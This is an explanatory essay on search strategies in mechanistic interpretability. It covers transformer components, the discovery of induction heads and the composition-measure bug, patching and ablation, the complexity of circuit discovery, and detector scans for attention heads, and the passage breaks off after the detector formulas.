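# Search strategies for discovering interpretable mechanisms in large language models

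## What a mechanism is and how large the search is

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers often compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Developers design the training process, which adjusts a language model's numerical weights until the model predicts text well, but they don't write the procedures the model ends up using. Researchers have to recover those from the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

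A mechanism is a set of model parts whose interaction explains how the model produces some behaviour. A well-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "James Bond" has occurred once, an induction head raises the probability of "Bond" after the next "James". Finding a mechanism means picking out a few parts among thousands, so the difficulty depends on what the parts are and how many combinations there are to consider.

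### The parts of a transformer

Most language models use the transformer architecture, which predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. The sizes given here are for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case. Nanda lists them in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

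The model first turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to the stream, much later layers can still read what an early layer wrote unless some layer cancels it.

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer has 12 heads that run in parallel. Each head copies information from selected earlier tokens to the current position. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector at one position, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a vector scaled by the result to the stream. Only attention moves information between positions, and it never moves it backwards, so the vector at a given position depends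 only on that token and the ones before it.

After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum of contributions, a researcher can multiply one head's contribution by this matrix separately to see, apart from a normalising step, how much that head raised or lowered the score of "Paris" or "Rome".

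*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this additive structure, starting with the smallest transformers. A transformer with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A prediction can depend on earlier text only if an attention head carries information from there to the current token.

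### Where to read and what to copy

An attention head performs two separable operations. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at the current position $i$ and $x_j$ for the one at an earlier position $j$. Leaving out normalisation and a scaling constant, the head gives each earlier position a score:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

Here $W_Q$ turns the current vector into a "query" and $W_K$ turns the earlier vector into a "key", and the score is high when the two line up. A softmax over the scores produces attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to one. The head then adds this to the stream at position $i$:

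$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head reads from, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them and in what form. In GPT-2 small, each matrix has rank at most 64, so a single head reads from and writes to only a small part of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and heads can easily avoid interfering with each other.

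A head's queries and keys have no meaning separately, so the product matrix is the thing to interpret. In a 2023 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, a lead author on the Anthropic work, pointed out that rotating all of a head's queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged.

The separation also causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues found frequently in trained one-layer models. Suppose one head attends back to "keep" and makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". What the head copies depends only on the source token, "keep", and not on which later token attends to it. So the same head must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". These errors show on a small scale that a correct account of the parts can explain otherwise baffling mistakes.

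### The induction head, step by step

For example, a model might have to predict what comes after the text "James Bond sat down. The barman greeted James". We assume that each name is one token.

1. At the position of "Bond", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token immediately before and copies the identity of "James" into a spare part of the residual stream. The vector at "Bond" now carries two pieces of information: the token here is "Bond", and the token before it was "James".
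2. At the second "James", an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token, "James".
3. The induction head forms its keys from the spare part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote. The key at "Bond" holds "James", so it matches the query, and most of the attention goes to "Bond".
4. The output-value matrix of the induction head copies the identity of the token at that position. The logit of "Bond" goes up.

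The head can match on one piece of information and copy another because it uses separate matrices for the two operations. In step 3, an earlier head's output shapes a later head's keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. If the current token has not occurred earlier, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. The match depends on two tokens being the same, regardless of their meaning, so the procedure also works on repeated sequences of random tokens.

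Induction heads in trained models don't always follow this strict rule. "James" is a poor case for it, as Nanda conceded on AXRP, because a comma or "said" may also follow the name. A match on the last five tokens is much better evidence than a match on one. Nanda reported that Redwood Research had studied a two-layer model and found that its induction heads did only moderately well when restricted to strict one-token matching, and clearly better when they could use several nearby tokens. After correcting a software bug in their own analysis, Elhage and colleagues likewise found that two of their induction heads drew partly on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The four steps do describe the core of the mechanism, but a search that accepts only the strict version may undervalue heads that match more loosely.

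The mechanism needs two attention layers in a standard transformer. The vector at "Bond" that enters the first layer contains only the token "Bond" and perhaps its position, so a key computed from it can't encode "preceded by James". A head in an earlier layer has to add that information, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, $m$-dimensional vectors and $p$ bits of numerical precision solves the induction task on all inputs of length $n$, then $hmp = \Omega(n)$, meaning that the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the input length. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a constant number of heads, a constant width and precision that grows only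 as $\log n$.

The proof uses a communication problem. Alice holds $k$ bits. Bob holds an index and wants the bit at that position, and only Alice may send a message. She has to send at least $k$ bits, since she does not know which one Bob wants. The proof turns this into a sequence in which a marker precedes each of Alice's bits. Bob sets every marker to 0 except the one before the bit he wants, which he sets to "?", and he adds another "?" at the end. His bit followed the earlier "?", so a model that continues the pattern after the final "?" outputs it. In a one-layer model, the attention output at the last position is a weighted average over the earlier tokens, and Alice can summarise her tokens' share of that average in roughly $mp$ bits per head. A small one-layer model that solved the task would therefore let her send fewer than the required $k$ bits.

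This bound describes growth, so we can infer little from it about any particular size. A single layer with the heads and width of GPT-2 small, at 16-bit precision, already has $hmp$ above 100,000, so the bound alone does not rule out induction over a text of a thousand tokens. The evidence for trained models is empirical. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Their one-layer models did a cruder kind of copying, though it came close to induction in one case. Where the tokenizer splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph", a head could attend from "R" back to an earlier unsplit "Ralph" and predict "alph". More than two layers appear unnecessary even for stricter versions of the task, since *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent induction heads that match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

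### Intervening on a part

Attention patterns show which positions a head attends to, but a head may attend to a position without affecting the output. To find out what a part contributes, researchers change it and rerun the model.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average over many inputs, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Setting the contribution to zero is the simplest version and the most criticised. Later layers may never have received a zero there in training, so the damage can be due as much to the unusual value as to the loss of the component. Using the average avoids some of this problem. With either method, a null result is hard to interpret. Nanda described heads in GPT-2 small that matter a great deal to one grammatical task, yet the model does about as well without them because a head in a later layer compensates when they are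 deleted.

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from a run on a different input. Nanda's example uses two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves every internal value, then runs the Colosseum prompt with a single value overwritten by its saved counterpart. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that value carried the information that separates the two landmarks. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of which patches affect the answer. Most have no effect. In the early layers, the patch that matters is at the last token of "Colosseum". The effect moves over a band of middle layers, and after that only patches at the final token of the sentence matter. The map shows that the model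 moves what it has retrieved about the landmark to the position where it produces the answer.

Nanda rightly counts patching among the more rigorous techniques, because the inserted value is one the model really produces. But what patching can reveal depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts call for a city, so whatever makes the model answer with a city at all is the same in both runs, and patching between them will not reveal it.

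### Counting the candidates

Induction needs two heads working together, and other behaviours may need many more components. Researchers usually formalise a mechanism as a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets the user choose the components, which may be neurons, heads or something else. Researchers commonly test a candidate circuit by holding everything outside it at zero or at an average value and checking whether the behaviour remains. The candidate counts for GPT-2 small are as follows.

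| Candidates | Number | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 12 layers × 12 heads |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 66 pairs of layers × 144 |
| Triples of heads in different layers | 380,160 | 220 triples of layers × 1,728 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 12 layers × 3,072 |
| Pairs of neurons | about 680 million | 36,864 × 36,863 ÷ 2 |
| Paths through the attention heads | about 2.3 × 10¹³ | 12 heads or none, at each of 12 layers |
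| Sets of heads | about 2.2 × 10⁴³ | 2¹⁴⁴ |

The searches at the top of the table take little compute. One run over a sample of text yields the attention patterns of all 144 heads, so scoring every head takes hardly more compute than scoring one. Ablating the heads one at a time takes 144 runs, and ablating every pair of heads in different layers takes 9,504, which is still easy because GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards. Testing every possible set of heads, as in the bottom row, would take around 7 × 10²⁶ years even at a billion sets per second.

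A large space does not by itself make a search hard. A list of 100 names has far more possible orderings than GPT-2 small has sets of heads, yet a computer can sort it almost instantly. The difficulty depends on whether a shortcut exists. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this for multilayer perceptrons with single neurons as the units, and finds that many versions of the problem almost certainly have no shortcut. Given a network, an input and a size limit, finding a circuit within the limit that reproduces the network's output on that input is NP-hard. This means that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, or when the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest. Finding a circuit that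 agrees with the network on all inputs is harder still.

Adolfi and colleagues also found easy versions, which look a lot like what interpretability researchers do in practice. One is to find all neurons that respond above some threshold on one set of inputs and below it on another, which amounts to scoring units one by one. Another is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, and at least one neuron in it whose removal stops it from doing so, with no guarantee that the other neurons are all needed. Adolfi and colleagues think automated patching algorithms, such as the one in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), are well suited to finding circuits of this kind, and that this explains why their circuits often contain superfluous parts.

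These are worst-case results, and a trained model might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental record suggests otherwise. The proofs are relevant to neuron-level search in transformers, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, but they do not directly establish how hard it is to search over 144 heads.

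All the counts also assume that heads and neurons are sensible units, which Sharkey and colleagues doubt. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, possibly because the model represents more features than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis), and a single head can also have several functions. Better units might make each mechanism smaller and easier to describe, but there may be many more units to search.

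Every workable method restricts the search. Some methods choose a pattern in advance and score individual components against it. Others choose one behaviour and trace only the parts that affect it. A method may also change the units of analysis, or use the point in training when an ability appears as a clue to where to look. Each restriction makes some mechanisms easy to find but misses others.

### What kind of tool, and for what kind of question

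In his AXRP interview, Nanda sorts the techniques along four axes, one of which runs from general tools to specific ones. Activation patching is general, since it applies to any behaviour for which someone can write a suitable pair of prompts. A specific tool looks for one kind of circuit. To find previous-token heads, for example, one runs the model on some text and averages each head's attention to the token just before the current one. The few heads that score very high are the previous-token heads. The program is trivial and works on any model, but it finds only previous-token heads, so someone has to have thought of the pattern beforehand. Sharkey and colleagues draw a related distinction between starting with components and working out what role they play, and starting with a role and looking for components that fill it.

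Two more axes are the strength of the evidence and the labour involved. Nanda places guessing a neuron's job from the texts that activate it most strongly at the suggestive end of the evidence axis. The guess can depend on which texts are used. In the language model BERT, researchers found neurons that seemed to be about dates and facts on Wikipedia text but about something else, such as song lyrics, on other text. The labour also varies, since some tools run automatically over every attention head, while others need a person to study weights for weeks.

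The remaining axis separates exploratory from confirmatory work. Exploratory work is a quick, subjective search for hypotheses that relies on plots and hunches. Confirmatory work tries to disprove a hypothesis. For induction heads, the exploratory step was noticing, on a page of *Harry Potter*, that certain heads attend to earlier copies of the upcoming token. The confirmatory step was predicting that the same heads would do so on repeated random tokens, and then checking.

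Separating exploration from testing matters more when the search is large. Anyone who scores 36,864 neurons on a small sample will find some that score highly by chance. Confirming those results requires new data and a hypothesis specific enough to fail. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour, but its developers told Nanda that it also works for exploration, because a failed test sometimes shows where the hypothesis went wrong.

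## How induction heads and other mechanisms were found

Two papers from the AI company Anthropic document the discovery of induction heads. Elhage and colleagues described the heads in December 2021. Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) added evidence from larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Both papers end with a detailed statement of who did what. These statements, along with a lecture and an interview, show fairly well how the heads were discovered, although the order of some steps remains unclear.

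### Starting with the smallest models

Chris Olah, who led the work, came to language models from image recognition. He had spent about eight years on vision models and less than one on transformers when he gave the lecture transcribed in Stanford's *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, shortly before the first paper appeared. The vision work had convinced him that a network's weights contain readable algorithms. One of his examples is a neuron that responds to cars, using input from a wheel neuron and a window neuron. Its weights from the wheel neuron are positive at the bottom of the image and negative at the top, and it responds to windows at the top but not at the bottom. He therefore expected to find algorithms in transformers too, but did not assume which ones.

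Nelson Elhage and colleagues narrowed their search by studying transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, which Elhage had created for the purpose. They hoped to find simple patterns that they could later look for in larger models. They left out the MLP layers partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they call the omission a major weakness of the paper.

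Without MLP layers the mathematics is much simpler. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the model is linear, and its output is a sum of terms, one for each path from an input token to the prediction. In a two-layer model, a path can bypass the heads, go through one head, or go through one head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues measured how much the paths of each length matter by running the model several times with frozen attention patterns:

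1. In the first of these runs they save each head's output but add nothing from the heads to the residual stream. Only the direct path is left, and they record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts.
2. In the next run they add the outputs saved in the run before, and save the new ones. This lets in the paths through a single head.
3. The run after that lets in the paths through two heads. The drop in loss between one run and the next is the contribution of the paths of that length.

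Paths through two heads contributed little. In his lecture, Olah put their effect at about 0.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Single heads contributed far more, especially those in the second layer, so the remaining task was mainly to explain that layer's 12 heads.

### What the records show

In their contribution statement, Elhage and colleagues credit Olah with discovering induction heads. They credit others with related work, including Catherine Olsson, who characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads, and Neel Nanda, who improved the team's understanding of how heads combine. They add that nobody could fully separate the contributions. Elhage and Olsson also built an internal website where colleagues could edit a text and watch the attention patterns and other internal values change. The team describes the website as very important to their thinking, but they don't mention it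 elsewhere in the paper.

According to the statement in the second paper, by Olsson and colleagues, Olah first noticed the "induction bump" in a two-layer model. This is a short, visible bump in the loss curve early in training. He suggested checking which predictions changed most over the bump, and from there connected it to in-context learning. Neither statement gives dates or makes clear whether he noticed the bump or the heads first.

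In the lecture, Olah begins with the bump, the point during training when models suddenly get much better at predicting tokens late in a text. Two-layer models make this jump but one-layer models never do, so he asks what the second layer adds. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* illustrates the difference. A one-layer model can complete "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor" with "Smith" because it learned in training that "Smith" is a common name. It fails with "Gigamuru", an invented name it has never seen, while a two-layer model can copy either name.

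Olah then examines what the second-layer heads copy. A head's output-value matrix, combined with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, gives a table of how attending to each token changes every token's logit. A positive eigenvalue of this table means that attending to some group of tokens makes the same group more likely, which amounts to copying. By this test, 7 of the 12 second-layer heads are copying heads. Olah shows one of them on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. When "Dursley" appears again, split into "D", "urs" and "ley", the head attends to the token just after the earlier match, from "D" to the earlier "urs" and from "urs" to the earlier "ley".

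In the paper, Elhage and colleagues find the same heads in a different way. They first compute how strongly each second-layer head draws on each first-layer head. This picks out a small group of heads whose keys depend strongly on an earlier head (K-composition), and only then do they look at that group's attention patterns. The path measurements come later, as a check. Both versions were written to teach, not to log the research. In both, the team chose the models and tools in advance, and someone then had to notice something odd in a picture.

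Nanda suggested two reasons why the team found this mechanism before others. He argued on AXRP that induction heads are very useful to the model, because most next tokens are hard to predict with any confidence, whereas a model that recognises a 30-token repeat after the first five tokens can easily predict the other 25. The heads are also easy to spot. If tokens 0 to 30 of a text recur as tokens 100 to 130, each repeated token attends exactly 99 positions back, and a plot of the attention pattern shows a diagonal stripe.

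Nanda joined Anthropic after the discovery and cautioned that he could not speak to its history. But the explanation fits the paper, in which Elhage and colleagues tell readers to look for off-diagonal lines. In their plots, they also multiplied each attention weight by the size of the vector that the head would copy from that position, which made the stripe easier to see. An idle head attends to the first token, where that vector is small, so the idle attention mostly disappears from the plot.

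There seems to be no written first-hand account of the moment of discovery. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos* is a set of informal talks on the team's early thinking, with a warning that errors are very possible. The Gradient's 47-minute podcast interview, *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (2022), includes a segment of less than four minutes on induction heads. Olah's lecture, the closest written source, gives his reasoning but no dates.

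### The bug in the composition measure

The paper's version of the story has a complication. For every pair of heads, Elhage and colleagues wanted a number for how much the later head reads of what the earlier head writes. For K-composition, with $h_1$ as the earlier head and $h_2$ as the later one, they defined it as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

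The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The researchers then subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. The resulting diagram showed a few second-layer heads with strong K-composition with a single first-layer head, and almost no other composition. The first-layer head was a previous-token head, and the second-layer heads were induction heads.

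After publication, the team found a bug in the software library behind this diagram. To save computation, the code changed the order of the matrices in the product. That is harmless for some quantities, since $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues. It is wrong for the Frobenius norm. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

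Here $AB$ is zero and has norm 0, while $BA$ has norm 1. In the same way, the code should have computed the first of these two norms, and instead computed the second or another reordering like it:

$$\lVert W_Q^{h_2\top} W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1}\rVert_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1}\, W_Q^{h_2\top}\rVert_F$$

In both products, $W_K^{h_2}$ stands next to $W_O^{h_1}$, so both depend on whether the later head's keys read what the earlier head writes. In the faulty version, $W_V^{h_1}$ also stands next to $W_Q^{h_2\top}$, so the result also depends on whether the later head's query uses the same information that the earlier head copies. An induction circuit meets both conditions. In the James Bond example, the previous-token head copies the identity of "James", and the induction head builds its query from the identity of "James". The faulty measure responded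 very strongly to such pairs and filtered out other kinds of composition, which made it, by accident, close to an induction-head detector.

The bug seems to have made the induction heads easier to find, but the discovery did not need it. Elhage and colleagues write that they first looked at these heads because of their high K-composition. If that is literally true, the faulty number led them to the right heads. But the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads is just as important in the corrected diagram, so correct code would probably have led to the same heads, with more distractions around them. The lecture also reaches the heads without using the composition measure.

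The error distorted the conclusions. Because the diagram was so clean, the paper reported that the model had only one significant type of composition, involving only one first-layer head. The published correction shows more composition. On AXRP, Nanda called the general claim about small two-layer models "probably just wrong" and pointed to experiments by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

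The bug also weakens one argument in the paper. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the query-key term to confirm that the heads match identical tokens. They considered whether this was circular, since they had selected the heads for K-composition, and answered that strong K-composition need not produce positive eigenvalues. That is still true, because a norm does not depend on sign, and a head that avoided matching tokens could have scored just as high. But the faulty measure had already favoured heads whose queries and keys use the same kind of information, so the selection was less independent of the eigenvalue test than the team realised when writing the paper.

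The circuit is real, even though the original diagram of it was wrong. The better evidence for it comes from tests that do not use the measure, such as the one on repeated random tokens. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a replication on other two-layer models. Redwood replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and compared the change in loss with the change from ablating the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect. A simple one-token matching rule recovered about 65% of the induction head's effect, and matching on two tokens added another 10%.

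### Five other discoveries

Other well-known discoveries differ in how much the researchers had settled before they looked.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, settled almost everything except the answer. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where the sum starts again at 0 after 112. Models trained on such tasks show grokking: they first memorise the training examples, and only much later, and rather suddenly, get new examples right. The researchers set out to recover the full algorithm. They noticed that the model's internal values rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased, which led them to the solution. The model turns each number into an angle. For a few frequencies $w = 2\pi k/113$, it represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ by their sines and cosines and combines them with identities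 such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by summing $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies $w$. The score is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. Nanda had focused on the trained network, and he said on AXRP that the explanation of what happened during training "just fell out".

In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn a token into the next one in a familiar sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They tested heads by giving them a token from such a sequence and checking whether they raised the score of its successor. They found such heads in several model families, in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Separate analysis of how the heads work showed that, across different models, they relied on similar features that encode a number's remainder after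 division by 10. One successor head also had unrelated functions, such as completing acronyms.

Earlier work on a grammatical task in GPT-2 small had found heads that lowered the score of the correct answer, and nobody could say why a model would learn that. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of a second "love". This behavior corrects for overconfident copying elsewhere in the model and accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. It also explains part of the compensation that makes ablation results hard to interpret. If a researcher removes a head that copies too much, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the output changes less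 than expected.

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked how models find one relevant sentence in a very long text. They already knew from induction heads that an attention head can locate a token and copy it, and this guided their search. They hid a sentence in a long document, asked a question about it, and scored each head by how often it attended to the token the model was copying into its answer. Fewer than 5% of the heads scored well. When the researchers disabled these heads, the models still wrote fluently but made up answers. The same heads were already present in versions of the models trained only on shorter texts.

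The most recent case began with global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience that describes the brain as many specialised systems working separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that the other systems can read. People can usually put such information into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for representations with the same property in Anthropic's Claude models. For every word in the vocabulary, their method finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point. They call these patterns together the J-space. Many circuits share these representations, so the J-space is a broader kind of finding than an individual head.

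The patterns revealed more than what the model was about to write. In examples from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the pattern for "ERROR" became active while the model read code with a bug that nobody had mentioned. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. After the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. The search method did not rely on assumptions about silent reasoning, although the theory did, because it gives the workspace a role in deliberate thought.

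The theory's proponents also influenced the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the Anthropic report was still changing while they wrote their commentary, partly in response to their questions. Some of the findings they discuss came after their first draft. Readers therefore can't assume that the researchers fixed every test before seeing the first results.

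| Mechanism | Starting point | Expected | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Two-layer models without MLP layers | Some readable algorithm | Heads attend to the token after an earlier match |
| Modular addition | One small model, one exact task | A complete algorithm for addition | The model treats numbers as angles |
| Successor heads | A test for moving one step along a sequence | Heads that pass it in many models | Shared remainder features, and unrelated functions in one head |
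| Copy suppression | Heads that lower the right answer's score | An explanation of the odd effect | One main function on all kinds of text |
| Retrieval heads | A lookup task, with induction heads as a template | Heads that copy from far back | Very few heads, present before long-text training |
| J-space | A theory of conscious access in the brain | Representations that the model can put into words | Unspoken steps of reasoning |

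The table follows the published accounts. Researchers write those accounts after they know the answer, so some of the searches were probably less orderly than they look here.

### Different meanings of chance

In all six cases, the researchers had a question in mind and had decided where to look. Luck still played a part in several, though "luck" can mean different things.

Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, sorted the sociologist Robert K. Merton's collection of historical examples into four types. A search with a clear target may solve a different problem, or solve the intended one by an unexpected route. A search without a target may happen to solve an existing problem, or produce something that becomes useful only later. Yaqub also distinguishes the ways such luck arises, including through errors.

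The team wanted to know what two-layer models do, and induction heads were a large part of the answer. The unrelated functions of the successor head are a better example of finding something that nobody was looking for. The route to induction heads may still have been unplanned if the composition bug led the team to them through the faulty diagram, but the lecture gives some reason to doubt that it did.

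More often, researchers noticed an anomaly. The discovery of copy suppression began with one, and the periodic values in the addition model were another. What counts as an anomaly depends on what the observer expects, so noticing one is not pure luck. Planned work on one-layer models had shown Olah that ordinary copying heads attend to a token and then predict the same token or a similar one. When he examined the two-layer model, he could therefore recognise that a head that looked one token past the match was unusual. Someone who had started with the two-layer model might have seen only another complicated attention pattern.

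Philosophers of biology Craver and Darden (2013) describe a similar process in *In Search of Mechanisms*. Researchers start with an incomplete sketch of a mechanism, then gradually fill in the gaps and rule out alternatives, often revising their description of the phenomenon they wanted to explain. This account fits induction heads well. Olsson and colleagues admit that the first paper defined them vaguely. The team had found several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and called the heads that showed them induction heads. Only in the second paper did they settle on a precise criterion, based on behaviour with repeated random tokens. So it may be a mistake to look for a single moment of discovery.

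Craver and Darden also describe how scientists borrow the outline of a known mechanism to explain a new case, as Wu and colleagues did with retrieval heads. Having an outline makes a search much more predictable, but somebody has to find the first example without one.

All six examples are successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often a planned search works. Teams that choose a small model, build good tools and find nothing of interest rarely publish the result. Writing down the expected result before looking takes little effort and lets a researcher later tell a prediction from a surprise, which is very hard to do from a finished paper.

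### Are visible mechanisms over-represented?

Induction heads may have been found first partly because they produce a visible stripe in attention plots, so mechanisms without a visible pattern may remain undiscovered. The known examples give this some support. Four of the six in the table are types of attention head, and plotting a head's attention shows where it reads from. MLP layers have no equivalent plot, although they hold about two-thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues thought the share they could understand without accounting for MLP layers was even smaller than the remaining third, because many heads interact with those layers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah recalled that the team had no way to extract features when it wrote the paper.

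This shows that researchers looked for mechanisms where their tools worked. It doesn't yet show that visible mechanisms are over-represented, because the total number of mechanisms is unknown and six famous discoveries are not a random sample.

The J-space gives a rough idea of how much one kind of search can miss. It was found by searching for representations that the model can put into words, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, according to Anthropic. When the researchers removed its most active contents, the model's performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing, but the model still wrote fluently, classified the sentiment of texts, and picked facts out of passages about as well as before. The search therefore found an important part of the model but missed most of its processing. The rest of the activity could contain many mechanisms or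 a few large ones, so these results don't show how many mechanisms the search missed.

The early discoveries may over-represent visible mechanisms partly because they over-represent important ones. Nanda gave usefulness as a reason alongside the stripe, and the two are hard to separate. A model that benefits greatly from an operation may use many heads for it and perform it cleanly, which makes the operation easy to see as well as important. Nanda said on AXRP that he and his colleagues had found induction heads in every transformer they had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters, which a mere accident of plotting would not produce.

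Whether researchers notice a pattern also depends on what they know to look for. Olsson and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had published similar attention patterns from translation and speech recognition, where the model attends to the word or sound it is about to convert. These plots showed something close to the stripe years before anyone described the general mechanism, but the resemblance to induction became clear only in retrospect. It was harder to notice because the plots usually labelled each step with the token the model produced, not the token it had just read.

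Even a clear plot may show only part of a mechanism. A previous-token head looks trivial in a plot, and the plot doesn't show that an induction head depends on it. Gradient-based methods can miss mechanisms that are obvious in a plot. They estimate a token's importance from how much the output would respond to a tiny change in that token's representation. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a tiny change makes almost no difference. Elhage and colleagues warn that such a method could then assign little importance to the token that made the match possible.

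Searches that do not start from pictures are therefore a useful comparison. Filan (2024) interviewed Hoogland about one of them in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. Hoogland's group found a "multigram circuit" in a language model with the help of the refined local learning coefficient, a numerical measure from a mathematical theory of learning. One example proves little about the overall bias, but it shows that researchers can find a circuit without first noticing it in a picture.

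A direct test of the bias is possible in principle. In a later note on the framework paper, Olah mentions a tool by Lindner and others that compiles ordinary programs into transformers. One team could use such a tool to build models containing known mechanisms, some with striking attention patterns and others without, and ask a second team to find them. Comparing the second team's success rates for the two groups would measure the bias, at least for artificial models.

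## Scanning every component for a known pattern

Once someone has described a mechanism, looking for further examples of it is fairly routine. A researcher turns the description into a detector, a score that a program computes for every component of a model, and then studies the components that score highest. A scan has five steps:

1. State the pattern as something a program can measure. "Attends to the previous token" qualifies and "helps with grammar" does not.
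2. Choose inputs on which only the intended mechanism would produce the pattern.
3. Run the model and score every component.
4. Inspect the top of the list by eye, on ordinary text as well as on the test inputs.
5. Ablate or patch the top components to see whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

The order saves compute, because ablation needs a separate run for each head. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as $N^{1.33}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, because larger models have more heads and each run takes more compute. A model 1,000 times as large therefore needs about 10,000 times the compute. They ablated every head in their small models but none in their large ones.

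### Two detectors for attention heads

Write $A_{ij}$ for the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. On a text of $T$ tokens, the previous-token score of a head is

$$S_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

The induction score uses a sequence of $n$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself:

$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

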